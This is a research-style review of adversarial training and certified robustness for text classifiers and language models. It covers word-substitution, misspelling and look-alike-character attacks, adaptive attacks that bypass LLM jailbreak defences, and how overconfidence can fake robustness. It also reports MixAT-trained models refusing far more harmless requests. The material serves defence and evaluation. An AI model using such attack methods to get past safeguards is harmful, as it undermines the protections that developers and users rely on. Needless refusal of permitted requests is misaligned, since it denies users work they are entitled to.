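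| Training of BERT | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| SMART | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| SMART without the smoothness penalty | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| SMART without the penalty on quick changes | 85.4% | 71.2% |

On MNLI, most of the gain depends on the smoothness penalty. On RTE, either penalty alone gives nearly all of the gain, so the improvement of almost eight points is poor evidence that adversarial perturbations in particular help. Any method that prevents overfitting on such a small dataset might have done as well.

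### Better accuracy or better protection?

Miyato and colleagues wrote that their method of training on perturbed embeddings was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". An attacker can only submit words, and the perturbed embeddings don't match any word, so an attacker can't produce them.

The perturbations are also too short to reach another word. In the IMDB experiment each embedding had 256 numbers, and the rescaling gives a typical embedding a length of about √256 = 16. After adversarial training, the nearest neighbours of "great" had a cosine distance from it of at least 0.159, which puts them about 9 units away if both vectors have the typical length. Miyato and colleagues found that a perturbation of length ε = 5 for the whole review worked well. Even if all of it went to one word, it would fall well short of the nearest synonym. Spread evenly over an average review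 of 239 words, it would move each word by about 0.3.

With a small ε, the permitted region contains none of the substitute words, so a classifier can resist every perturbation in the region and still fail when someone swaps a word. The calculation therefore counts against Zhu and colleagues' claim that an attacker who changes embeddings is strictly stronger than one who changes text, because the first can reach points that the second cannot. That claim would be true if the region also contained every substitute word.

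Zhu and colleagues measured how far the loss could rise within a small region of embedding space. On RTE, the typical rise was about 40% smaller with FreeLB than with ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues used ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, and SMART raised RoBERTa's accuracy on it from 51.9% to 56.9%. The ANLI examples are real text, but they weren't written to fool the SMART model, so the test is easier than an attack on the model itself. Neither group attacked its models with word substitutions.

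Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, tested Miyato and colleagues' approach against word substitution. They tried values of ε from 0.1 to 1 for each word and kept the one that gave the best accuracy under attack. They used a genetic attack, which repeatedly combines and changes its most promising altered texts. On IMDB, an LSTM's accuracy under this attack rose from 1.0% to 20.1%, while its clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84.6%. The accuracy of a convolutional network, which reads a few neighbouring words at a time, rose from 7.0% to 36.7% under attack, and its clean accuracy fell by almost three percentage points.

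Whether embedding-space training improves clean accuracy more than robustness depends heavily on ε. Researchers who tuned it for ordinary text gained a point or two of clean accuracy, while Dong and colleagues, who tuned it for attacks, gained far more robustness and lost some clean accuracy. Even so, a classifier that labels 20% of attacked reviews correctly offers little protection.

Results for larger models are more encouraging. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, an improved version of FreeLB did better than the other defences they tested, including some that were years newer. It also raised clean accuracy on a news dataset by 0.6%.

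### Covering all the synonyms

Miyato and colleagues' perturbations fill a ball of radius ε around the original vectors. The ball misses the synonyms when ε is small and includes unrelated words when ε is large. Dong and colleagues replaced the ball with the convex hull, which fits the synonyms exactly. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the permitted words' vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

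Suppose a word and its two synonyms have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging them with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives the point (0.3, 0.2), and all such weighted averages form a triangle, the convex hull of the three words. The smallest upright box around the words is a square with twice the triangle's area, and its fourth corner, (1, 1), is not one of the words. The difference grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With four words arranged in the same way in three dimensions, the hull fills a sixth of the box.

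To find the worst point in the hull, Dong and colleagues adjust the weights by following the gradient, with a softmax function to keep them valid. The result is usually a blend of several synonyms, which still matches no real word, so they add a penalty that pushes most of the weight onto a single synonym. This penalty raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, an attack that replaces the most influential words first.

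With the hull in place of the ball, the LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack was 79.0% instead of 20.1%, and its clean accuracy was 82.5%. The test favours the method, because the attacker used the same synonym list as the training. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, so it did worse than the much smaller LSTM on both measures.

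Much of the protection seems to come from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues took the vectors from a classifier trained on the hull, kept them fixed, and used them in a new LSTM with ordinary training. This LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard vectors. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.1% compared with 88.5%.

Training on the hull still relies on a search, which can miss the worst case. A developer could get a guarantee by giving all synonyms the same vector, since swapping them would then change nothing. But synonyms form chains that can connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, linked each word to its permitted substitutes, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent"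 and "terrible".

### Proving that no substitution works

Jia and colleagues obtained a guarantee without merging words by using interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition. For every number in the network, the method computes a range that must contain the true value, whichever substitutes the attacker chooses. It starts with the input, where the range for each number in an embedding runs from the smallest to the largest value among the permitted words. It then carries these ranges forward through the layers.

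With a weight of −2 and a bias of 1, an input of 0.2 gives −2 × 0.2 + 1 = 0.6, and an input of 0.6 gives −2 × 0.6 + 1 = −0.2. Any input between 0.2 and 0.6 therefore gives an output in [−0.2, 0.6]. The lower input gives the higher output because the weight is negative. If the next layer turns negative numbers into zero, as many do, the range becomes [0, 0.6].

At the last layer, each label has a range of possible scores. Suppose "positive" scores between 1.2 and 2.0 and "negative" between −0.5 and 0.9. The lowest score for "positive" is above the highest for "negative", so no combination of permitted substitutes can change the prediction. That proves the classifier robust on this text, a result known as certified robustness. The ranges also limit the loss. In the worst case, the scores are 1.2 and 0.9, so the loss on a positive review is at most 0.55. Certified training minimises

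(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper limit on the loss

where κ sets the balance between the two. It is a form of adversarial training in which a calculated worst case replaces the attack.

The calculated worst case can be far worse than the real one. Suppose one part of the network outputs *x*, another outputs −*x*, and a later layer adds them. The true sum is always 0. But the method treats the two as independent, so if *x* is between 0.2 and 0.6, it adds [0.2, 0.6] to [−0.6, −0.2] and gets [−0.4, 0.4]. Such errors build up from layer to layer. A network can learn weights that keep the ranges narrow, which is why the method works much better on networks trained with it. Jia and colleagues started with narrow ranges and widened them during training. Using the full width from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points. They also added a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that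 the synonyms fit more tightly into a box, and without it they could certify no more than 52.2% of reviews.

The main test used a convolutional network on IMDB reviews, half of which had more than 10³¹ permitted alterations. It compared certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each review.

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
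|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of reviews on which no permitted alteration fools the classifier lies between the figures in the two columns. The attack figure may be too high because an attack can miss an alteration that would work, and the certified figure may be too low because the certificate can fail to cover a review that is in fact safe. The two figures are less than a point apart after certified training, but after data augmentation the true share could be almost anything up to 35.2%. Augmentation did better on shorter texts, reaching 68.5% under attack in a sentence-comparison task, against 75.0% for certified training.

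Certified training also takes little compute. Each epoch took two to four times as long as in ordinary training, and computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. However, clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% accuracy on its training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limit how many changes the attacker can make. Jia and colleagues' boxes allow every word to change at once, which makes the ranges wider than they need to be for a limited attacker. Huang and colleagues list every version of the sentence with one change and multiply each shift in the embedding by the number of changes allowed. The convex hull of the resulting points contains every sentence with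 up to that many changes, and the method needs only the hull's corners to compute the ranges for the first layer.

They worked with short texts, so they could also try every permitted alteration and find the true accuracy. In one experiment, the attacker could replace up to three characters in a film-review sentence with characters from neighbouring keys. The adversarial training in the table used HotFlip, an attack that uses the gradient to choose its changes.

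| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy when every alteration is tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Some permitted alteration fools an adversarially trained classifier on most of the sentences that HotFlip fails to break. HotFlip could not change the prediction for "you've seen them a million times", for example, but changing "seen" to "sern" did. Tested with HotFlip alone, adversarial training looks slightly better than certified training, and it lowers clean accuracy less. The gap between HotFlip and a full test of every alteration depends on how many alterations there are. With synonyms instead of typing errors, a sentence had at most 5,136 permitted versions instead of about 1.4 million, and adversarial training reached 76.8% accuracy under HotFlip and 74.6%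 in the full test. Certified training reached 76.5% in the full test, a small advantage.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one text and one list of allowed changes. Jia and colleagues allowed each word up to eight neighbours as substitutes, so their guarantee does not cover other substitutes, inserted or deleted words, or paraphrases. About a quarter of the test reviews had no certificate, either because the classifier got them wrong or because the ranges were too wide.

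The guarantee also depends on the quality of the list. If swapping in one of the neighbours changes the correct label, a certified classifier will keep its original prediction and be wrong. Certified training can make this error more likely than ordinary training would, because it trains the network to give the same prediction for every word in the list.

Jia et al. and Huang et al. both used small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT but could not get a usable result, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) says that interval methods do not suit models that read characters or pieces of words. This claim is too strong for characters, since Huang et al. certified a character-level network, but it would still cover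 BERT, which reads pieces of words.

Some other methods can certify a model regardless of its architecture. SAFER, for example, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and derives its guarantee from the combined result. In the comparison in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER's clean accuracy had to drop from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness, because its random substitutions link many unrelated words. The paper's own method, designed for deep networks, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. Large pretrained models can therefore be certified against synonym substitution, but not through the interval training that worked well on small models.

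Research from 2026 has not removed that limit. *S-GBT* (2026) proposes a new way to bound a network's output, partly because an earlier method, ARC, becomes less effective as the attacker is allowed to substitute more words. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applied interval training to seven kinds of network on IMDB reviews. The networks included Mamba, a recent recurrent design, but no transformer, the design behind BERT and most large language models. Three of the training runs produced classifiers that gave almost every review the same label. Such a classifier is useless, even though it is easy to certify because no substitution changes its answer.

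### Generative models

Training on perturbed embeddings is more common for generative models, where finding attacks in actual text takes especially large amounts of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, took ten gradient steps to find a small change to a prompt's embeddings that made a harmful answer more likely. They then trained the model to refuse when given the changed embeddings, and also trained it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. This needed 299 times less computation than R2D2, which searches for actual strings of text to add to the prompt, and it made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters more resistant to attacks that use real text. *MixAT* (2025) used a stricter test, which counted a harmful prompt as a failure if any of several attacks succeeded. For Zephyr-7B, the failure rate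 was 100% with no defence, about 70% with Xhonneux and colleagues' method and 77.5% after training on paraphrased prompts alone. MixAT paraphrases a prompt and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase, which reduced the failure rate to 15%. Alternating between paraphrases and perturbed embeddings from batch to batch gave 22.5%, so most of the improvement came from using both kinds of example, and less came from combining them in the same prompt. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It answered 98.8% of these before training and 74.0% after MixAT, compared with about 50% after training on perturbed embeddings alone.

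## How is a gain in robustness measured?

Researchers measure a gain in robustness by testing how much harder the classifier is to fool after adversarial training. The result depends on the test, and the same classifier can look almost immune in one and barely improved in another. The easiest test to pass uses stored adversarial examples, which are texts that an attack produced to fool the old classifier. A harder test reruns the training attack on the new classifier, so that the search can find its new weaknesses. The hardest test runs different attacks on the new classifier, ideally including one designed to defeat this particular defence.

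### One classifier, several tests

Yoo and Qi used all of these tests on classifiers trained with A2T, except an attack designed to defeat A2T. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets: IMDB film reviews, single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, Yelp business reviews, and SNLI, a sentence-pair task like MNLI. They trained each model three times from different random starting points and attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts.

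The table shows the results for BERT. The first row gives the share of stored examples that the new classifier labelled correctly, so higher is better. The other rows give attack success rates after ordinary training and after A2T, so lower is better.

| Test | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored TextFooler examples | 94.0% | 57.6% | 87.2% | 42.0% |
| A2T's own attack, rerun | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
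| TextFooler, rerun | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE, rerun | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS, rerun | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO, rerun | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

On IMDB, the new classifier labelled 94% of the stored TextFooler examples correctly, but when Yoo and Qi ran TextFooler on the new classifier, the attack still succeeded on 66% of reviews. The gap was wider on Yelp, where the classifier labelled 87% of the stored examples correctly but the rerun attack succeeded slightly more often than before training. With 1,000 texts, that two-point increase could be chance, and so could the one-point improvement on Rotten Tomatoes. On both datasets, the rerun attack shows far less improvement than the stored examples suggest.

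Testing on stored examples overstates the new classifier's robustness. Researchers keep only texts that fooled the old classifier, so it scores zero on them by definition. Almost any other classifier would score higher, even one with no defence, because it would make mistakes on slightly different texts. The attack also stopped as soon as it had fooled the old classifier, so it never searched for substitutions that would fool the new one.

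On IMDB, A2T raised accuracy under TextFooler from roughly 14% to 32%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 94%. Across both models, all four datasets and the four attacks not used in training, the attack success rate fell in 30 of 32 comparisons, though often by very little. The exceptions were TextFooler against BERT on Yelp and BAE against RoBERTa on SNLI, where it rose by 0.4 points.

Yoo and Qi also tested whether extra training text helps when it doesn't come from an attack. They trained other classifiers on about the same number of new texts from two ordinary augmentation methods: back-translation, which translated the originals into German and back, and SSMBA. On IMDB, back-translation reduced the success rate of the A2T attack on BERT from 42.9% to 33.1%, and SSMBA reduced it to 29.5%. Adversarial training with A2T reduced it to 12.7%, but part of that gain probably comes from training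 on more varied text. Against a different attack, SSMBA lowered the success rate from 76.6% to 59.6%, slightly more than A2T, which lowered it to 61.7%.

A2T improved robustness with little or no loss of accuracy on unperturbed text. This clean accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. It fell only on SNLI, by 0.1 points for BERT and 0.4 for RoBERTa.

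A variant called A2T-MLM had greater drawbacks. It takes its substitutes from a masked language model, which predicts the words most likely to fill a gap in a sentence, instead of from a list of near-synonyms. A word that fits the gap can still change the sentence's meaning, since "good" and "bad" both fit in "the acting was ___". Clean accuracy fell in all eight cases, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points. The variant protected better than A2T against BAE, which also uses a masked language model, but on Yelp it raised TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 55.9% to 67.7%. That increase is too large to dismiss as chance, and testing with only the training attack would have missed it.

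### Why the training attack is a weak test

Yoo and Qi report that in most earlier studies of input-space training for text, researchers tested the classifier only against the attack they had trained it on. They call the resulting improvement "hardly surprising", and their own results show that it can be a misleading guide to robustness against other attacks. On SNLI, A2T training cut the A2T attack's success rate by 71%, but TextFooler's by only 5%. Some of this difference may come from TextFooler's looser constraints, which let through more substitutions that change the correct label. The A2T attack is also easier to resist because it can change at most 10% of the words.

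Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise against using the same attack for training and testing, even if it is the strongest one known. Training adjusts the classifier to that attack, so a different attack may be stronger afterwards. Training can also make the attack's search fail without removing the classifier's weaknesses. In what researchers call gradient masking, for example, the gradient near an input may point in a useless direction while a nearby input still fools the classifier.

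Testing against more attacks gives better evidence of robustness only if the attacks differ. TextFooler takes its substitutes from the same kind of adjusted embedding space as A2T, so the two are fairly similar. PWWS and PSO provide better evidence because they take theirs from databases of word meanings, WordNet and HowNet respectively. But all the attacks in Yoo and Qi's experiment substitute words, so it can't show how A2T would perform against misspellings, added sentences or paraphrases of the whole text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* similarly criticises research on language models for focusing on particular attack algorithms, which obscures the wider range of threats.

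Any attack can miss alterations that would work, as HotFlip did, and random testing is especially likely to miss them. In Carlini and colleagues' example, a system fails once in a billion inputs, so a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly.

For this reason, Carlini and colleagues consider an adaptive attack the most important part of an evaluation. Rerunning an existing attack adapts the altered texts to the new classifier, but they also want researchers to work out why the defence might stop existing attacks, and then change those attacks or design new ones to get around it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how to do this for thirteen defences. For each defence, the researchers read the paper that proposed it for reasons it might fail, then built an attack around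 the most promising reasons.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) refers to more than 50 published defences that adaptive attacks bypassed. It predicts that outside researchers will test defences for large language models less often, because the attacks take so much computation. Some researchers have still run these tests. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

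### When confidence imitates robustness

An attack can also fail because of the classifier's probabilities, even when its labels are as easy to change as before. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this for text. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% probability are correct. Many networks are overconfident, and extreme overconfidence can disrupt an attack's search.

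Before the softmax function turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, a developer can divide all the scores by a number *T*, called the temperature. With two labels whose scores differ by *d*, the probability of the higher-scoring label is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*))

Suppose the scores for "positive" and "negative" differ by 2. At a temperature of *T* = 1, the probability of "positive" is 0.88. Suppose also that an attack ranks words by deleting each in turn, and that the difference falls to 1.5 without one word and to 0.5 without another. The probability then falls to 0.82 or 0.62, so the second word matters more. Dividing by *T* = 0.01 instead makes the differences 200, 150 and 50, and a computer rounds all three probabilities to 1, so the attack cannot rank the two words. But the temperature does not change which label has the higher score, so every text that fooled the classifier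 at *T* = 1 still fools it.

Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes. They lowered the temperature of an ordinary classifier after training, and its accuracy under TextFooler appeared to triple, from 17.8% to 54.4%. They also compared how the attack ranked the words in each text before and after the change. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

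The problem can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues found it when they adapted an adversarial training method from image recognition that rescaled every weight update to the same length. Updates normally shrink as the classifier gets better at its training examples, but updates of constant length keep pushing the scores apart. This is probably why the classifier ended up almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction. The same rescaling made other classifiers overconfident too, including one with no adversarial training.

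To check whether a gain is real, Raina and colleagues recalibrate the classifier before attacking it. They choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on a set of labelled texts, run the attack on the rescaled classifier, and then test the original classifier on the altered texts. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler with and without recalibration.

| Training of DeBERTa | Clean accuracy | Attacked directly | Attacked after recalibration |
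|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, then made overconfident | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Embedding-space | 88.2% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Embedding-space, with rescaled updates | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| Input-space, on spelling changes | 87.1% | 22.4% | 22.4% |

Recalibration removed the apparent gains of the overconfident classifiers but left the smaller gains of ordinary adversarial training intact. It also preserved the gain from input-space training on spelling changes, which had raised accuracy under the attack used in training from 20.1% to 37.4%. The finding therefore doesn't imply that adversarial training in general works by disrupting an attack's search. Yoo and Qi did not report testing A2T with recalibration, but nothing in their training procedure is known to cause extreme confidence.

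Very low confidence can also make an attack less effective. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until every prediction was close to 50%, accuracy under a spelling attack rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Ordinary recalibration barely changed that result. To bring accuracy back down to 22.0%, they had to search for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage. This search takes much longer than ordinary recalibration, so they recommend the latter as the minimum for every evaluation.

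Some of Carlini and colleagues' older checks could also have revealed the problem. One is to attack a similar, undefended classifier and test the defended one on the resulting texts. These texts should do less damage than a direct attack on the defended classifier, but they did more when the defence was the method adapted from image recognition. That classifier's accuracy was 61.1% when Raina and colleagues ran PWWS on it directly, but 50.0% on texts that PWWS had altered to fool an ordinary classifier. After recalibration, the direct attack lowered accuracy to 23.1%. Stored examples like these can therefore expose a failed attack, although they still greatly overstated this classifier's robustness.

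Another check is to use an attack that relies only on the predicted label. The model's confidence can't affect such an attack, but it needs far more queries. Researchers can also loosen the limits on the attack. With no limits, it should succeed every time, since it can replace a positive review with a negative one, so any failure means something is wrong with the attack.

Recalibration requires the classifier's scores, so an attacker who receives only rounded probabilities can't use it to undo the overconfidence. The overconfidence may therefore be a real obstacle for some attackers. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because developers can rarely keep that secret.

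### A remedy that needs the same test

Raina and colleagues also used temperature during training to make classifiers more robust. They divided the scores by 200, which brings the probabilities closer together. The network has to move the scores for different labels much further apart to reduce the loss, so an attack may have to change them more to flip the label. With recalibration before each attack, this raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under the spelling attack. Clean accuracy fell by one point. On a dataset of tweets, though, accuracy under TextFooler rose by less than a point.

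If developers then use such a network at the normal temperature, its widely separated scores make it extremely overconfident. The remedy can therefore create the same false appearance of robustness it was meant to remove, and developers can measure its real benefit only after recalibrating the network.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) tested high-temperature training, at a temperature of 10, alongside other defences on six datasets. For DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%, while FreeLB lowered it to 8.6%. The gain of 38 points is almost five times the 8 points that Raina and colleagues found with the same type of model, dataset and attack. Wang and Lin used the attacks' default settings and describe no recalibration, so much of their gain may come from disrupting the attack's search. It is impossible to say how much, because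 the two studies used different training temperatures.

Wang and Lin also report that the average number of queries needed for a successful attack rose from 101 to 180, and they treat a higher number as a sign that a classifier is harder to attack. An attack that ranks words in the wrong order would also need more queries, so this measure can't distinguish real robustness from the illusion of it. Their ranking of high-temperature training far above embedding-space training is therefore unreliable until someone repeats the comparison with recalibration.

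Later work on other models raises the same issue. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that high training temperatures make image classifiers much more robust to gradient-based attacks, a kind of attack that extreme confidence can disrupt. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) compares the labels that filters for language models give to a text and its paraphrases. It confirms that changing the temperature after training can't create or remove a disagreement between two labels when the threshold is 50%. This illusion therefore doesn't affect a test on fixed paraphrases, although such a test still has the other limits of stored examples.

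### What an evaluation should report

Success is easier to measure for classifiers than for models that write text, because a label is either right or wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that someone has to judge whether a generated answer is harmful. Yet they find that many evaluations of the simpler problems, which researchers have studied for a decade, still lack rigour.

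Recent guidance mostly builds on Carlini and colleagues' advice from 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still follows their checklist, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that the search has run long enough. These attacks suit images, and researchers who work on text have fewer options. Wang and Lin note that TextAttack includes only attacks from before 2021. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed attack software can invalidate a robustness result, and presents a benchmark that ranks implementations by how well they find a model's weaknesses.

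Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence could pass every item on a checklist and still be useless. Without the following information, however, a reader can't tell how much a defence has improved a classifier:

- **The threat model.** This includes the exact value of every limit on the attack.
- **Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, before and after.** The comparison should use an otherwise identical classifier, and preferably also one that received the same amount of extra text without any attack. Wang and Lin recommend testing on the whole test set, since many studies use only a small part of it.
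- **Attacks on the final classifier.** At least one should change text differently from the training attack, and at least one should target the defence itself.
- **The share of texts that withstand every attack.** If two attacks each fool the classifier on 40 of 100 texts, together they may fool it on anything from 40 to 80. Separate averages hide this.
- **The search budget.** Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps to check that the success rate stays the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues add that a success rate at one fixed number of queries hides the attacker's costs, so researchers should also report how much computation the attack used.
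- **Results after recalibration.** A gain that disappears at another temperature is not a gain in robustness.
- **The code, the trained model and all attack settings.** When a group that included Carlini re-examined a set of defences in 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing them.

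## Does training against one attack protect against others?

Developers have to choose their training attacks before they know which attacks a classifier will face, so adversarial training is much more useful if it also protects against attacks not used in training. Protection often transfers between attacks that change a text in similar ways, such as two kinds of misspelling, but it does not transfer reliably between attacks as different as misspelling a word and adding a sentence.

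### Three early experiments

Studies of input-space training from 2017 and 2018 seem to contradict each other. They are now mainly of historical interest because their models predate BERT and the researchers generated their adversarial examples only once.

In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) designed an attack that misspells the most influential words in a text, for example by turning "Artist" into "Artsit". They generated 20,000 adversarial examples and trained a classifier on these and the original texts for 10 epochs. Accuracy on adversarial examples rose from about 12% to 62%, and accuracy on ordinary text fell slightly.

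Classifiers can learn to resist this attack unusually easily. Many classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" vector. Swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting a letter therefore almost always produced the same input, and the classifier only had to learn to classify text without a few important words. In a separate test, a spelling corrector raised accuracy without retraining from 12% to 75% when the attack replaced one letter per word. When the attack deleted two letters per word, accuracy rose only from 14% to 34%.

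Jia and Liang retrained one of their question-answering systems on examples of their own attack, which changes some words in the question, picks a fake answer from a fixed list and combines the two into a statement. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." They added one such sentence to the end of every training paragraph and trained on both the altered and original paragraphs. They then tested the system on the same attack and on a variant that used other fake answers and put the sentence at the start of the paragraph.

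| Test paragraphs | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| Sentence added at the end | 34.8% | 70.4% |
| Sentence added at the start, with new fake answers | 34.3% | 39.2% |

The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few familiar wrong answers, such as "Jeff Dean", but it had learned very little about how to tell whether a sentence answers the question.

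In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm to replace words with near-synonyms. The attack fooled a film-review classifier 97% of the time while changing about 15% of the words. They then added 1,000 adversarial examples to the 25,000 training reviews and trained a new classifier. The new classifier labelled nearly all of those 1,000 examples correctly, but the same attack fooled it just as easily on new reviews.

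The amount and variety of the training examples explain much of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues used twenty times as many examples as Alzantot and colleagues, and nearly all of Gao's misspellings had the same effect on the input. Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack changes different words in every review, so their 1,000 examples, or 4% of the data, covered very few of the possible substitutions. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of every review, which gave some protection against a genetic attack. Jia and Liang used plenty of examples, but they all shared a position and a small set of answers, which gave the system an easy pattern to learn.

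### Why similar attacks should transfer

Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to particular changes in its input. For a small change, the effect on the loss is roughly the sum of each input number's change multiplied by its gradient. Suppose the input has two numbers, with gradients of 3 and 4, so an attack that adds 1 to the first number raises the loss by 3. If training on this attack reduces the first gradient to 0 and leaves the second at 4, an attack that adds 0.9 to the first number and 0.1 to the second raises the loss by 0.4 instead of 3.1. But an attack that adds 1 to the second number still raises the loss by 4.

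Swapping a word is too large a change for this sum to be accurate, and training can also shift the second gradient in either direction. Still, the example explains why protection should transfer between attacks that move the input in similar directions, and why there is no reason to expect transfer between attacks that don't.

For training against one attack to protect against another, the two attacks' changes have to be similar as inputs to the network, even if they look different to a reader. Gao and colleagues' word-level classifier, for example, converted both "Artsit" and "Artst" to the same "unknown" vector. Changes that look identical to a reader may also be different inputs, since a classifier receives a Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" as unrelated characters.

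*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests this idea on a BERT classifier for text messages. The researchers altered a tenth of the training spam with two attacks, one inserting ordinary characters and the other invisible ones. They tested the classifier on seven other attacks and compared it with a classifier trained on all nine. Five of the seven were visible edits, such as extra spaces or deleted letters. The other two were look-alike characters from other alphabets and hidden codes that change the order in which a phone displays the text.

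| Attack | Accuracy with ordinary training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Hidden reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

On the five visible edits, the classifier trained on two attacks came within 2.3 points of the one trained on all nine, but on look-alike characters it was 19.8 points behind. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* concludes that protection transfers almost perfectly within a family of attacks and much less well outside it.

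The figures support this conclusion less clearly than they seem to. BERT classified 94% to 97% of the visibly edited messages correctly before any adversarial training, so adversarial training could improve this very little. On look-alike characters, training on two other attacks achieved about two thirds of the improvement that training on all nine did, which is a lot of transfer between attacks that supposedly have little in common. One possible explanation is that, because the researchers altered only spam, the classifier learned to treat strange characters of any kind as a sign of spam. That would help against many attacks but could also make it block legitimate messages that contain such characters.

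### Word substitution under common rules

Li and colleagues' 2021 benchmark compared eleven defences, including one of their own, under the same limits on the attacker. It shows how much transfer varies even when every attack substitutes words. Unlike TextFooler, BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context. The table gives BERT's accuracy under each attack for six of the defences.

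| Defence | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Input-space training | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| Convex hull of synonyms | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |

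FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' improved version of FreeLB, removes the limit ε on perturbation size and takes more steps, 30 for news and 10 for film reviews. RanMASK hides random words in many copies of a text and combines the predictions.

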